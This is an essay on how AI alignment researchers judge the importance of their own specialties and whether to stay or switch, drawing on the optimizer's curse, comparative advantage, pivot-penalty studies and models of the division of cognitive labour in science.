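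Two interpretability researchers might both start from an impartial probability of 20% that interpretability matters most. One wants this to be true, and the wish multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 4, so this researcher believes it at 50%. The other has no such wish but has seen unpublished results that are four times as likely if it is true, and so also believes it at 50%. If both then read a critique that is three times as likely if it is false, both drop to 25%. They will keep agreeing however much they both read, provided that the wish doesn't change and distorts nothing else.

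If we could directly measure how much specialists want their own field to matter most, we could distinguish motivated reasoning from greater knowledge or prior conviction. Usually we have only a proxy, such as ten years in the specialty, and those years bring evidence as well as a motive. An unmotivated Bayesian with suitable priors would reach the same beliefs as a motivated specialist. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) avoids this problem by controlling when people acquire a motive, but nobody can do that with a researcher who chose interpretability a decade ago.

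The result is a limited defence because it guarantees only that suitable priors exist, and those priors might be ridiculous. If someone's confidence in interpretability makes sense only if they were 95% sure before seeing any evidence, that initial confidence still needs explaining. The result also doesn't cover experiments like Celniker and Ditto's, which measured prior beliefs directly.

### Honest and still too confident

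In the selection model, the newcomers overrate their specialty without any motivated reasoning. They all think it is worth about 65 points, when it is worth 50. Smith and Winkler explain why in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If we always pick the option with the highest estimate, we will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, even when each estimate is unbiased. Firms bidding for a contract have a similar problem, because the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

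Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that our estimate for the option we choose is right or too high on average. Call the option we chose C and the truly best option B. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, or we wouldn't have chosen it, and C's true value is at most B's. So C's estimate minus its true value is at least as large as B's estimate minus its true value. B's estimate is right on average, so this difference averages zero for B and at least zero for C.

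The size of the overestimate depends on how many options we compare. When the options are equally good, it averages 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten, which is where the model's 65 points come from. A student who has compared only interpretability with theory will overrate the winner by less than one who has surveyed the whole field, but has weaker grounds for claiming that it beats everything else.

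The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Suppose three specialties are worth 40, 50 and 60 points, and newcomers' impressions are as noisy as before. About 73% of newcomers will join the best one. The original paper implied that newcomers would overrate their choice by 2.2 points on average, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation, which raised this to 5.4.

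The size of the overestimate also depends on whether a newcomer's errors about different specialties are correlated. Someone who exaggerates the danger from AI may overrate every specialty at once, which has little effect on how the specialties compare. If errors about any two specialties have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate in the ten-specialty model drops from about 15 points to 11. But some errors raise one specialty while lowering another, which makes the overestimate larger. For example, a person who wrongly believes that we will get only one chance to build a safe system will overrate theory and underrate anything that relies on trial and error.

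The newcomers may still have chosen well. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that picking the option with the highest estimate can be sensible, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate. The newcomers had no better information, so they should join the specialty that looks best and then rate it lower than they did when they chose it.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes Smith and Winkler's remedy of combining each estimate with a prior. Suppose a newcomer thinks that specialties average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in their impressions has the same standard deviation. They should then halve the distance between each impression and 50, so 65 becomes 57.5. If all the impressions are equally noisy, their order won't change, so everyone will still put their own specialty first, but by a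 smaller margin.

Correcting for noise can change how a newcomer ranks specialties when some impressions are noisier than others. Suppose the true importance of specialties averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Theory looks like 75 to a newcomer who barely understands it, with an error of 20 points, and evaluations look like 65, with an error of 5. The newcomer should keep only a fifth of theory's lead over the average (10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2) and four fifths of evaluations' lead (10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8), which puts theory at 55 and evaluations at 62. So a specialty chosen on a speculative argument deserves a bigger discount than one chosen on results, though this doesn't prove that it is less important.

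Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities should come from, which is a good question for alignment because nobody knows how much its specialties vary in importance. If they vary by 20 points instead of 10, an impression of 65 with an error of 10 should only come down to 62. If they vary by 5, it should come down to 53. Still, a specialist who hasn't discounted their impression at all is probably too confident.

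### Equally able people who chose otherwise

The newcomers could judge more accurately by comparing their ratings. If ten of them did so, one from each specialty, each specialty would have one rating of about 65 from its own member and nine from the others averaging about 48, for an overall mean of 50. The insiders' excess disappears in the average because the errors that led each person to a specialty were independent of everyone else's.

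Even a single disagreement should affect my confidence. Suppose I put the odds at 4 to 1 that interpretability matters more than evaluations, and someone equally able, with separate evidence of the same strength, puts them at 4 to 1 the other way. If neither of us had any reason to favour either beforehand, the evidence cancels out and we should both be at 50%.

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Kelly objects to this sort of automatic compromise. He argues that if one person has weighed the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the first shouldn't have to adjust their view because of the second's mistake. That seems right, but two alignment researchers who disagree have little way to find out which of them weighed the evidence correctly.

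A better reason for specialists to keep their view is that other people's choices of specialty may be weak evidence of what those people think is important. Altair chose agent foundations because of comparative advantage. Other researchers go where the jobs are. Others may have been swayed by the same few essays, in which case their choices aren't independent. Most specialists probably haven't asked why others chose their fields, and they should find out before giving those choices much weight.

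### What experience can teach an alignment researcher

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experts' errors, while Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions within seconds. They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the signs an expert notices predict what will happen, and the expert needs long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and fire commanders can meet both, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also warn that experts can feel just as confident when the conditions fail, and that the same professional may have skill at some parts of a job and none at others.

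Alignment researchers get quick, repeated feedback on many technical judgments within their specialty. An interpretability researcher who predicts that a probe won't train properly finds out within hours or days, and may have made hundreds of such predictions. An evaluator soon learns whether a test is too easy, or whether rewording a question changes a model's answers. This feedback is about as good as what most engineers get, and an outsider who overrules these researchers on such points is likely to be wrong.

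Specialists have a harder time judging whether a result will carry over to the next generation of models. Feedback takes months, a researcher has seen only a few generations so far, and each one may behave differently from the last. It seems possible to develop some skill at this, but researchers get little practice.

None of the conditions for reliable expert judgment holds when researchers judge whether their specialty matters most for preventing a catastrophe. There is no series of past catastrophes from which to learn the warning signs. Nobody has practised, and feedback will come too late or not at all, because even if things go well, we won't know which specialty deserved the credit. Someone who has learned over years which probes work may feel equally sure that their specialty matters most, but they haven't learned that from the same experience.

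Specialists could reply that they rely on arguments, not intuition. Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't apply to arguments that anyone can check. But then the conclusion doesn't rest on the specialist's experience. An evaluator can assess the argument for interpretability, apart from its technical premises, about as well as an interpretability researcher can.

Specialists' knowledge often concerns what more work in their field would achieve, so it bears directly on marginal value. An interpretability researcher who says that ten more people could make a method reliable within two years is drawing on knowledge that outsiders lack. But to say that those ten people would do more good in interpretability than in evaluations, the researcher also needs to know what ten more evaluators could achieve, and on that they are an outsider.

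## The case for working where one is trained

A researcher can be right to stay in their specialty even if another one matters more. What they achieve depends on both how valuable the work is and how much of it they can do. Training in interpretability makes a researcher better at interpretability, even though it doesn't make the field more valuable. So an interpretability researcher can believe that evaluations matter more, say so in public, and still be right to keep training probes.

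Some researchers already choose projects in roughly this way. In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, describes testing whether models know when someone is evaluating them. Perez hadn't ranked this topic above others, but it seemed important, people were talking about it, and a few hours with a model could produce a result. When another group starts on the same idea and the two can't work together, Perez is often glad to leave it to them and do something else. According to the interview, this approach works best when there is plenty of easy, unexplored work, and junior researchers without a mentor probably shouldn't rely on it.

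### Value times output

Suppose one more unit of work is worth 3 points in evaluations and 2 in interpretability. After ten years in interpretability, a researcher can do 10 units a year there, but only 5 in evaluations. Staying is worth 10 × 2 = 20 points a year, and moving is worth 5 × 3 = 15. The researcher should stay, even though each unit of evaluations work is worth 50% more.

In general, the researcher should stay if their advantage in output from staying (here a factor of 2) is larger than the other field's advantage in value per unit of work (here 1.5). If a unit of evaluations work were worth 5 points, moving would produce 25 points and staying would produce 20.

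Much therefore depends on how widely fields differ in value. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin (2022) argues that careers differ enormously. If technical safety research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, adding 0.01% to the technical work does more good than adding 0.1% to the policy work. Being two or three times as productive in one's own field is seldom a good enough reason to stay when differences are that large, but it usually is if the specialties within alignment differ by only 50%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the specialties differ.

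The values also apply only to the next unit of work. If fifty people moved into evaluations at once, they would use up the best opportunities, and another unit of evaluations work might then be worth less than another unit of interpretability work.

The researcher also has to guess some of these numbers. They know from experience what they can do in interpretability, but can only estimate what they could do in evaluations. If they would rather stay, they can easily settle on an estimate of 5 units a year, even if the true figure is 7 and moving would come out ahead, 21 to 20.

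### Dividing two jobs between two people

Strictly speaking, comparative advantage is about how people should divide work. Suppose Ruth and Sam run a small lab that needs both probes and tests. In a year, Ruth can train 12 probes or write 6 tests, while Sam can train 4 probes or write 4 tests. Ruth is better at both. But the lab gives up 2 probes for each test Ruth writes and only 1 for each test Sam writes, so Sam has the comparative advantage in tests.

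If Ruth and Sam each spend half the year on probes and half on tests, the lab gets 8 probes and 5 tests. If Sam writes tests all year, while Ruth spends eight months on probes and four on tests, the lab gets 8 probes and 6 tests for the same amount of work.

People often confuse having a comparative advantage in some work with being the best at it. Sam can have a comparative advantage in writing tests even though Ruth writes them faster, if her lead is larger in other work. tlevin describes people who conclude that their comparative advantage can't be in technical research because so many of the researchers are smarter than they are. But if those researchers are ahead by even more in policy, technical research may be where the less able person should go.

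Comparative advantage doesn't determine how many tests the lab needs. Ruth and Sam should specialise in different jobs only if a test is worth between 1 and 2 probes. If it is worth more, both should write only tests, and if it is worth less, both should train only probes. So a researcher or team that appeals to comparative advantage, as Google DeepMind's interpretability group does, is also assuming something about the value of the work. When a field has too few tests, comparative advantage implies that Sam should switch to writing them before Ruth does, not that everyone should stay where they are.

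### Time to retrain

The interpretability researcher would get better at evaluations with practice. Suppose that after two years of retraining, in which they produce nothing, they could produce 8 units a year, worth 24 points. Over T years, staying is worth 20T points and switching is worth 24(T − 2). The two are equal when T is 12.

| Years of useful work left | Stay | Retrain for two years, then switch |
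|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 72 |
| 12 | 240 | 240 |
| 20 | 400 | 432 |
| 30 | 600 | 672 |

If retraining takes r years, staying is worth A points a year and the new work is worth B, switching is better when T is greater than rB / (B − A). This break-even point is proportional to the retraining time, so if the researcher could retrain in six months, they would need only three years of useful work to reach it.

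In most professions, people can expect to do useful work until they retire. Alignment researchers may have less time, because AI systems may take over their research or the catastrophe they are trying to prevent may happen first. A 30-year-old interpretability researcher who expects one of these within five years should stay in the field, while one who expects neither for thirty years should retrain, even if the two agree about everything else.

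Nobody knows when further work will stop mattering, so it may be better to assume a constant chance each year that it will. If we ignore retirement, switching makes the researcher's later work 1.2 times as valuable but delays it by two years. If the chance is 5% a year, switching is worth 1.2 × 0.95² ≈ 1.08 times as much as staying. At 10% a year, the ratio is 1.2 × 0.9² ≈ 0.97, so the researcher should stay. The break-even point is just under 9%.

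Benjamin Todd made a similar correction in a comment on tlevin's post. tlevin had guessed that delaying a policy career by a year reduces its lifetime impact by 10–20%, assuming that transformative AI is about 20 years away. Todd replied that this ignores the chance that transformative AI arrives later, when the person would be most productive. Assuming a 5% chance of its arrival each year, and productivity that grows by 30% a year up to a hundredfold, he estimated the loss at 6.6%. A year spent learning or exploring is then worth it if it makes the rest of the career about 7% better, which Todd thought might be quite achievable.

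### The skill and the years spent on it

The sunk-cost experiments give a reason to distrust people who stay because of what they have already put in. But the calculation above uses only the 10 units a year that the researcher can do from now on, not the ten years of training.

A colleague who reached the same level in two years should make the same decision as the researcher who took ten. If a new tool let any beginner do 10 units a year, the researcher's reason for staying would disappear, however long they had trained. Someone who says "I've put ten years into this" has a good argument if they mean that they are now very good at it, but not if they mean that leaving would waste those years.

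Specialised skill seems to be worth something. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares the same researchers at different times and finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation is associated with about 25% more citations per paper. The benefit shrinks over a career but doesn't become a disadvantage at any stage studied.

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports a similar result. In roughly the first 12 years of their careers, the most productive 10% of scientists switch topics less than average, but later they switch more. This doesn't prove that early switching is harmful, since people may switch because their work is going badly. Still, both results suggest that specialisation helps least late in a career, when researchers have the most training to regret abandoning.

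### How much impact researchers lose by moving

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the largest study of changing research direction, covering 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. It found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This "pivot penalty" holds in nearly all fields and at every career stage, and has grown over five decades.

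To measure how far a paper is from its author's earlier work, they compare the journals it cites with those the author cited over the previous three years. They count the citations to each journal, treat the two sets of counts as vectors, and calculate

Φ = 1 − (R_new · R_old) / (‖R_new‖ ‖R_old‖).

A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as its author's earlier work scores 0, and one that cites none of them scores 1. If an author used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the score is 0.5. For patents, the measure uses technology categories instead of journals.

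*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports a steep decline in the share of papers that were hits, meaning among the 5% most cited in their field and year. The share was 7.4% for the papers closest to their authors' earlier work and 2.2% for those furthest from it. For patents, the figures were 8.0% and 3.8%.

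Papers far from their authors' earlier work were even more outnumbered among the top 0.1% than among the top 5%, so the data don't support the idea that a big move is a gamble that usually fails but occasionally produces something extraordinary. These papers tended to combine sources in unusual ways, but without the grounding in conventional combinations that highly cited papers usually have. Reputation explains some of the penalty, but not most of it. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal in the same year, the penalty was only about 28% less steep.

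The Covid-19 pandemic tested whether working on an important enough problem makes up for the penalty, and for many researchers it did not. By May 2020, 4.5% of new scientific papers were about Covid, and their authors had moved unusually far (a median score of 0.82, against 0.60 for other papers). Because the papers were too new to have many citations, Hill and colleagues judged them by how often past papers in the same journals had been hits. Covid papers appeared in better journals on average, but the authors who had moved furthest did much worse than those who had moved least. The 45% of Covid papers with the largest moves did worse, on average, than papers on other subjects whose authors had stayed fairly close to their earlier work.

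Researchers may also change direction because their old work was going badly, which would make switching look more harmful than it is. The *Nature* version deals with this partly by looking at unexpected events that pushed people out of an area or drew them into a new one, and it found substantial penalties in those cases too.

If we took the hit rates at face value, a complete change of field would be worth making only if the new field were more than three times as valuable (7.4 / 2.2 ≈ 3.4). That threshold is too high for most moves within alignment, which are less drastic. An interpretability researcher who takes up evaluations would still cite many of the same machine-learning conferences, so the measure would count this as a fairly small move. A theorist who takes up interpretability would be closer to the extreme. The measure also compares each paper with the author's last three years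 of work, so someone who stays in the new field soon stops counting as a newcomer. (Using all of an author's earlier work led to similar conclusions.) The penalty is therefore a better guide to someone's first few years in a new field than to how good they will be after ten.

Citations are also a poor measure of what alignment researchers want to achieve. A test that leads a company not to release a dangerous model may get very few citations. And because hits are judged against other papers in the same field, a hit in a trivial field counts for more than an average paper in a vital one. The hit rates are therefore evidence about output but almost no evidence about value. Hill and colleagues did try two measures that don't depend on other academics' approval. Patents were 43% less likely to cite the papers furthest from their authors' earlier work than the closest ones, and the equivalent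 gap in the market value of patents was 29%.

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports a review of the working paper by one evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the results, but thought the study hadn't explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also thought other explanations were possible, such as the timing of rewards or changes in what journal editors want to publish, and objected to measuring distance by journals instead of fields. The complaint about the benefits of pivoting matters most for alignment, because someone who brings a neglected method into a specialty may help the people already there, and the study credits only the newcomer's own papers.

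### What it takes to persuade a scientist to move

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) asked how much money it takes to change scientists' plans. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside funds for a topic and invites applications. Myers compared how scientists responded to the size of the fund and to how close the topic was to their earlier work. Of 20 million pairings of a scientist with an invitation, about one in 1,800 led to an application.

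Scientists' closeness to a topic mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimates that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a scientist one standard deviation further from their past work. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year.

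One standard deviation isn't very far. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The virologist could next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys or a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and these two options differ by about one standard deviation. Most people outside virology would hardly call that a change of direction.

The estimate measures what scientists demand before they will move, which may overstate how much skill they lose by moving. Myers lists several possible reasons for the premium: a piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000, knowledge is specialised, and scientists have preferences about what they work on. A fourfold premium could reflect a real advantage in the old field or attachment to it, and the data can't separate the two. An alignment researcher also has less equipment to replace than a virologist, so moving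 should be easier in practical terms.

The funder may still get good value. Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may outweigh the additional cost. A funder who wants more evaluations work might therefore do well to make a generous offer and let researchers decide whether to move, since those who would give up least should be the most willing to accept.

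### Whether AI has made switching cheaper

AI systems can now explain an unfamiliar literature and write much of the code for an experiment, so changing fields may have become easier since these studies. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching (2026)* asserts that AI agents make it easier to work in an unfamiliar field. That seems likely, but nobody appears to have measured how much easier it has become, or whether the pivot penalty has shrunk.

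Researchers do seem to be moving between fields more. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and uses a distance measure similar to Hill and colleagues'. The average move shrank from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then grew to 0.242 in 2025. The share of authors publishing in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025. Established scientists accounted for most of the growth in the size of moves, while junior scientists' moves hardly changed in size.

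Easier switching would produce this pattern, but so could changes in funding or in how people collaborated after the pandemic. The scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing were already more adventurous before 2022. Zheng and colleagues also don't know yet whether the new work is any good, and more moves could simply mean that more people are incurring the penalty. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models (2026)* finds that scientists who use language models cite a broader range of literature, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether they understand it as well as a specialist would.

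Roles within research teams are becoming narrower. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) examined contribution statements from 117,211 papers in *PLOS ONE*. After the release of ChatGPT, each researcher did fewer kinds of tasks on a paper and shared fewer of them with co-authors, mainly in newly formed teams. The same people could still be working in more fields than before. Bianchini and Coroama also discuss the possibility that AI opens some tasks to non-specialists, while in others it mostly helps people who already have the expertise to use it well.

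If AI doubles the interpretability researcher's output in both fields, staying in interpretability is still better, by 40 points to 30. AI would have to help them more in evaluations than in interpretability to change that. Faster retraining could make a bigger difference, because the benefits of switching would come sooner.

### From "best for me" to "best for the field"

The arithmetic supports staying only for people who already have the skill. A student who could reach 10 units a year in either field, with the same amount of training, would produce 30 points a year in evaluations and 20 in interpretability. A funder deciding which kind of researcher to train faces the same choice. So an interpretability researcher who is right to stay should still advise students to train in evaluations, even though that is awkward to tell someone who has just joined the lab.

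A researcher can easily slide from "I should work on interpretability" to "interpretability is where people can do good work", and then to "the field needs more interpretability", because each claim sounds much like the one before. The researcher has honest grounds for the first. Altair keeps the claims separate, working on agent foundations while thinking that a typical recruit would do more good elsewhere. A researcher who doesn't separate them may give bad advice throughout their career, even if their decision about their own work wasn't a bad one.

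If every specialist stays for good reasons and trains students to do the same work, the field will keep whatever mix of specialties it happened to start with. Newcomers are the easiest to redirect because they have the least skill to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots (2026)* studied people who applied for a PhD in a different discipline from their earlier one. The average change of discipline lowered their chance of admission by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the controls used. Those who enrolled graduated at a rate about 11% lower at any given time, but how much they published early on and how often that work was cited did not differ significantly.

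tlevin's post gave advice to people at this stage. It argued that you can't tell whether you'd be very good at something until you try it, so you should begin with the work that would do the most good if you turned out to be very good at it. tlevin thought this was technical safety research, which at the time employed only 100 to 200 people full-time. Early-career effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their careers or money) should therefore try it for a few months, and rule it out only with good evidence. This makes sense for newcomers, who have little to lose by starting with value and checking their output later. tlevin was about 70% confident that more than half of them should try.

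In May 2023, eleven months after publishing the post, tlevin added a note withdrawing its conclusion. tlevin now thought most early-career people should try to contribute to AI governance, except those with outstanding research talent or a very strong fit for something else. The view changed mainly because governance had come to seem more tractable, and alignment research less so. tlevin still stood by much of the reasoning, including the advice to start with the most important work and move down the list only for good reasons.

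Tlevin had gone into policy, so the original post recommended a path its author hadn't taken, and the later note brought the advice closer to tlevin's own career. Someone might call that change a rationalization, but tlevin gave a reason for it that others can examine and dispute. Before the change, tlevin had also criticised their own reasons for choosing policy (an interest in it, a talent for writing and talking, and American citizenship) as too weak to justify skipping technical research.

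Suppose a student had followed the original advice and spent those eleven months learning interpretability. By the time of the note, they would have had some skill to lose by switching, so they might have been right to stay even if tlevin's new view was correct. But their decision to stay would not have been a good reason to recommend interpretability to the next student.

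## The case for a field of committed advocates

An interpretability researcher who overrates interpretability may still be good for the field. If everyone judged the specialties without bias and agreed on the best one, they might all work on it, and nobody would be working on the others if that judgment was wrong.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) illustrates the problem with chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. He imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston before the experiment and all switch to Lavoisier's theory once they hear the result. Each chemist is being reasonable, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because somebody should work on each theory when the evidence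 is so evenly balanced.

Kitcher thinks a field can benefit from committed advocates even when the evidence heavily favors the other side. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force was large enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. They may have been unreasonable, but geology was better off with them.

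### Why spreading out works

Suppose 100 researchers can choose between two approaches to the same problem. With unlimited effort, the first would have a 50% chance of success and the second a 30% chance. Each additional researcher raises an approach's chance by less than the one before. With n researchers, the first approach's chance is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.05n)) and the second's is 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.05n)). For simplicity, suppose also, as Kitcher does, that the two can't both succeed.

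| Researchers on the first approach | Researchers on the second | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 95 | 5 | 56% |
| 66 | 34 | 73% |
| 55 | 45 | 74% |
| 5 | 95 | 41% |

The hundredth person to work on the first approach adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success. That person would add about 1.5 points as the first to work on the second approach, even though it is the worse one.

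If the two approaches have long-run chances p₁ and p₂, N is the number of researchers and k measures how quickly effort pays off (0.05 here), Kitcher shows that the best number for the first approach is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

The result here is 55. The field should split only if kN is larger than ln(p₁/p₂), so a field of ten people choosing between the same two approaches should put everyone on the first.

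The gain from splitting people between approaches can also be small. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, use an example with two approaches, both of which can succeed. The better one succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) when n people work on it, and the other with probability m/(m + 50) when m people do. The best split of 100 people is 70 on the better approach and 30 on the other, which gives a 92% chance that at least one works. Putting everyone on the better approach gives 91%.

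Researchers don't need noble motives to spread out across different approaches. Kitcher imagines a community of "ruthless egoists" who only want the prize for solving the problem. If an approach succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning the prize, so the egoists avoid approaches with too many rivals. In the first example they split 66 to 34, which is almost as good as the best split and much better than all 100 working on the most promising approach.

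Strevens uses this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to explain why science gives almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society. Rewarding the first discoverer gives researchers a reason to weigh how promising an approach is against how many people are already working on it.

In practice, credit often goes to the person whose work people hear about first. When Rubin and Schneider simulated this, well-connected scientists won more of the credit for simultaneous discoveries, and newcomers joined the approach where people like them tended to get credit. The community moved away from the best split of scientists between approaches, even when it had started there. Romero adds in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that rewarding only the first discovery discourages scientists from checking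 whether it holds up.

Self-interest can also fail to spread researchers across approaches when an approach needs a critical mass of people. In a version of the example where each approach achieves very little with one or two people and reaches its full potential with 30, if all 100 researchers work on the first approach, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched to the second alone would have about a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches. But if a laboratory of ten switched together, each member would have about a 0.8% chance. Kitcher concludes that a community may benefit from laboratory heads who can take their people with them. A stubborn founder of a research agenda might serve the same purpose.

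### Giving up on the right answer too soon

Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know how promising each approach is, but in a model the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010, they have to find out. Simulated scientists choose between two methods whose success rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. In every round, each scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they think is better, looks at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They never try the method they think is worse, so if a run of unlucky results leads everyone to drop the better method, nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

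Something like this happened with stomach ulcers. Researchers had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused them, but in 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria, and most people abandoned the idea. The study had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. A Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958 couldn't publish his results and eventually had to pay a fine. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

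Zollman found two ways to make this kind of mistake less likely. One is for scientists to communicate less. Scientists arranged in a ring, each hearing only from two neighbours, took longer to agree than scientists who all heard from one another, but they were right more often because misleading results reached fewer people at once.

The other way to keep both methods in use is for scientists to be stubborn. In the model, a starting belief works like a record of imaginary earlier trials. A scientist who starts with three successes and one failure expects a method to work 75% of the time, and drops to about 50% after seeing it work in 500 of 1,000 real trials. A scientist who starts with 3,000 successes and 1,000 failures also expects 75%, but drops only to 70% after the same trials. When Zollman made his scientists this stubborn, the fully connected communities became the most reliable. Their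 members kept using both methods for a long time, and everyone could see all the evidence.

The two remedies didn't work together, because stubborn scientists in a ring often still disagreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. A community needs disagreement to last long enough for people to test both methods properly, and then to end.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-ran the simulations with many more settings and found that limiting communication seldom helps. With ten scientists and a gap of one percentage point between the methods, the ring's advantage was under 2%, and with a gap of 2.5 points it disappeared. With 100 scientists and the original tiny gap, the fully connected community found the better method 99.12% of the time. The ring always found it, but took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully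 connected community.

So isolation helps only when having few researchers, little data, or hardly any difference between the options makes learning hard. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think researchers who are stubborn or keep exploring are better than researchers who don't share results. They consider the need for a period of disagreement a much more robust finding than the benefit of isolation. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help teams solve problems, including individual inertia, work by prolonging that period.

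Alignment looks like a hard case because it has few researchers and poor data, but the models are too simple for anyone to say which settings describe it. Zollman's model also supports only a limited kind of stubbornness, in which scientists still update on every result. In another model, mentioned by Rosenstock and colleagues, some agents simply try to win everyone over to their view, and the well-connected communities did better.

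### Arguing one side

Committed advocates may also help a field by arguing with one another. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge other people's arguments. If they are right, people should be one-sided when they produce arguments, because they are trying to persuade, and more demanding when they assess someone else's, because they need to tell good arguments from bad ones. Two opposed advocates might then do better than one person who tries to be fair alone, because each looks hard for flaws the other has missed.

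Their most striking evidence comes from the card puzzle that Dawson and colleagues used to study motivated reasoning. About 10% of people solve it alone, but in one experiment 80% did in groups. Transcripts show that most people changed their answer only once someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, rather than deferring to a clever member. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two other comparisons with smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

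In an experiment by Trouche and colleagues (2015), people gave reasons for their answers to some problems and then judged reasons that supposedly came from others, though one set was their own. More than half of the people who didn't notice this rejected their own reasons. But Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that about half the participants did notice, and that these tended to be the ones who had done well on the problems. The others may just not have been paying much attention.

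One person can prove the answer to the card puzzle to another, but nobody can prove in the same way which specialty matters most. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that groups get very mixed results on other kinds of task. People can also be demanding without being fair. Taber and Lodge's students were demanding about the other side's arguments and still came away favouring their own. An interpretability researcher and a theorist may find real flaws in each other's case without either changing their mind, so most of the benefit may go to the people listening.

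The theory also predicts that discussion among people who already agree will make them more confident, since everyone contributes another argument and nobody attacks any. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students to judge eight short logical arguments, either alone or in groups of three to five. Groups did slightly better overall, averaging 6.07 correct answers against 5.70 for individuals. But on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups averaged 0.99 correct answers and individuals 1.22. A second study with 115 students found no significant difference on these arguments, so groups may not be worse at them, but they weren't better in either study. Interpretability researchers who discuss a weak argument for interpretability therefore shouldn't count on one another to notice that it is weak.

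### Whether alignment meets the conditions

Advocates help a field if they are spread across rival approaches in reasonable proportion and the people who choose between those approaches are less partial than the advocates. The evidence also has to settle the dispute in the time available. Alignment only partly meets these conditions.

Conviction doesn't ensure that researchers are well distributed among approaches. Kitcher's prize-seekers leave an approach when it gets crowded, but someone who is sure their approach matters most has no reason to. In the first example, a field with 95 devotees of the worse approach and 5 of the better one has a 41% chance of success, which is lower than if everyone had followed the crowd to the better approach.

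Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that safety research is concentrated in a few clusters. A few donors fund much of new researchers' training, including the MATS and ARENA programmes, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Researchers with the same training may make the same mistakes. *The simple economics of research portfolios* notes that similar projects have highly correlated risks, so twenty teams that learned the same methods from the same mentors may be only two or three separate bets.

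The specialties may not be rivals in Kitcher's sense. If preventing a catastrophe takes both interpretability and evaluations, the field has an even stronger reason to keep people in each, but neither group can say that its specialty is the one that matters.

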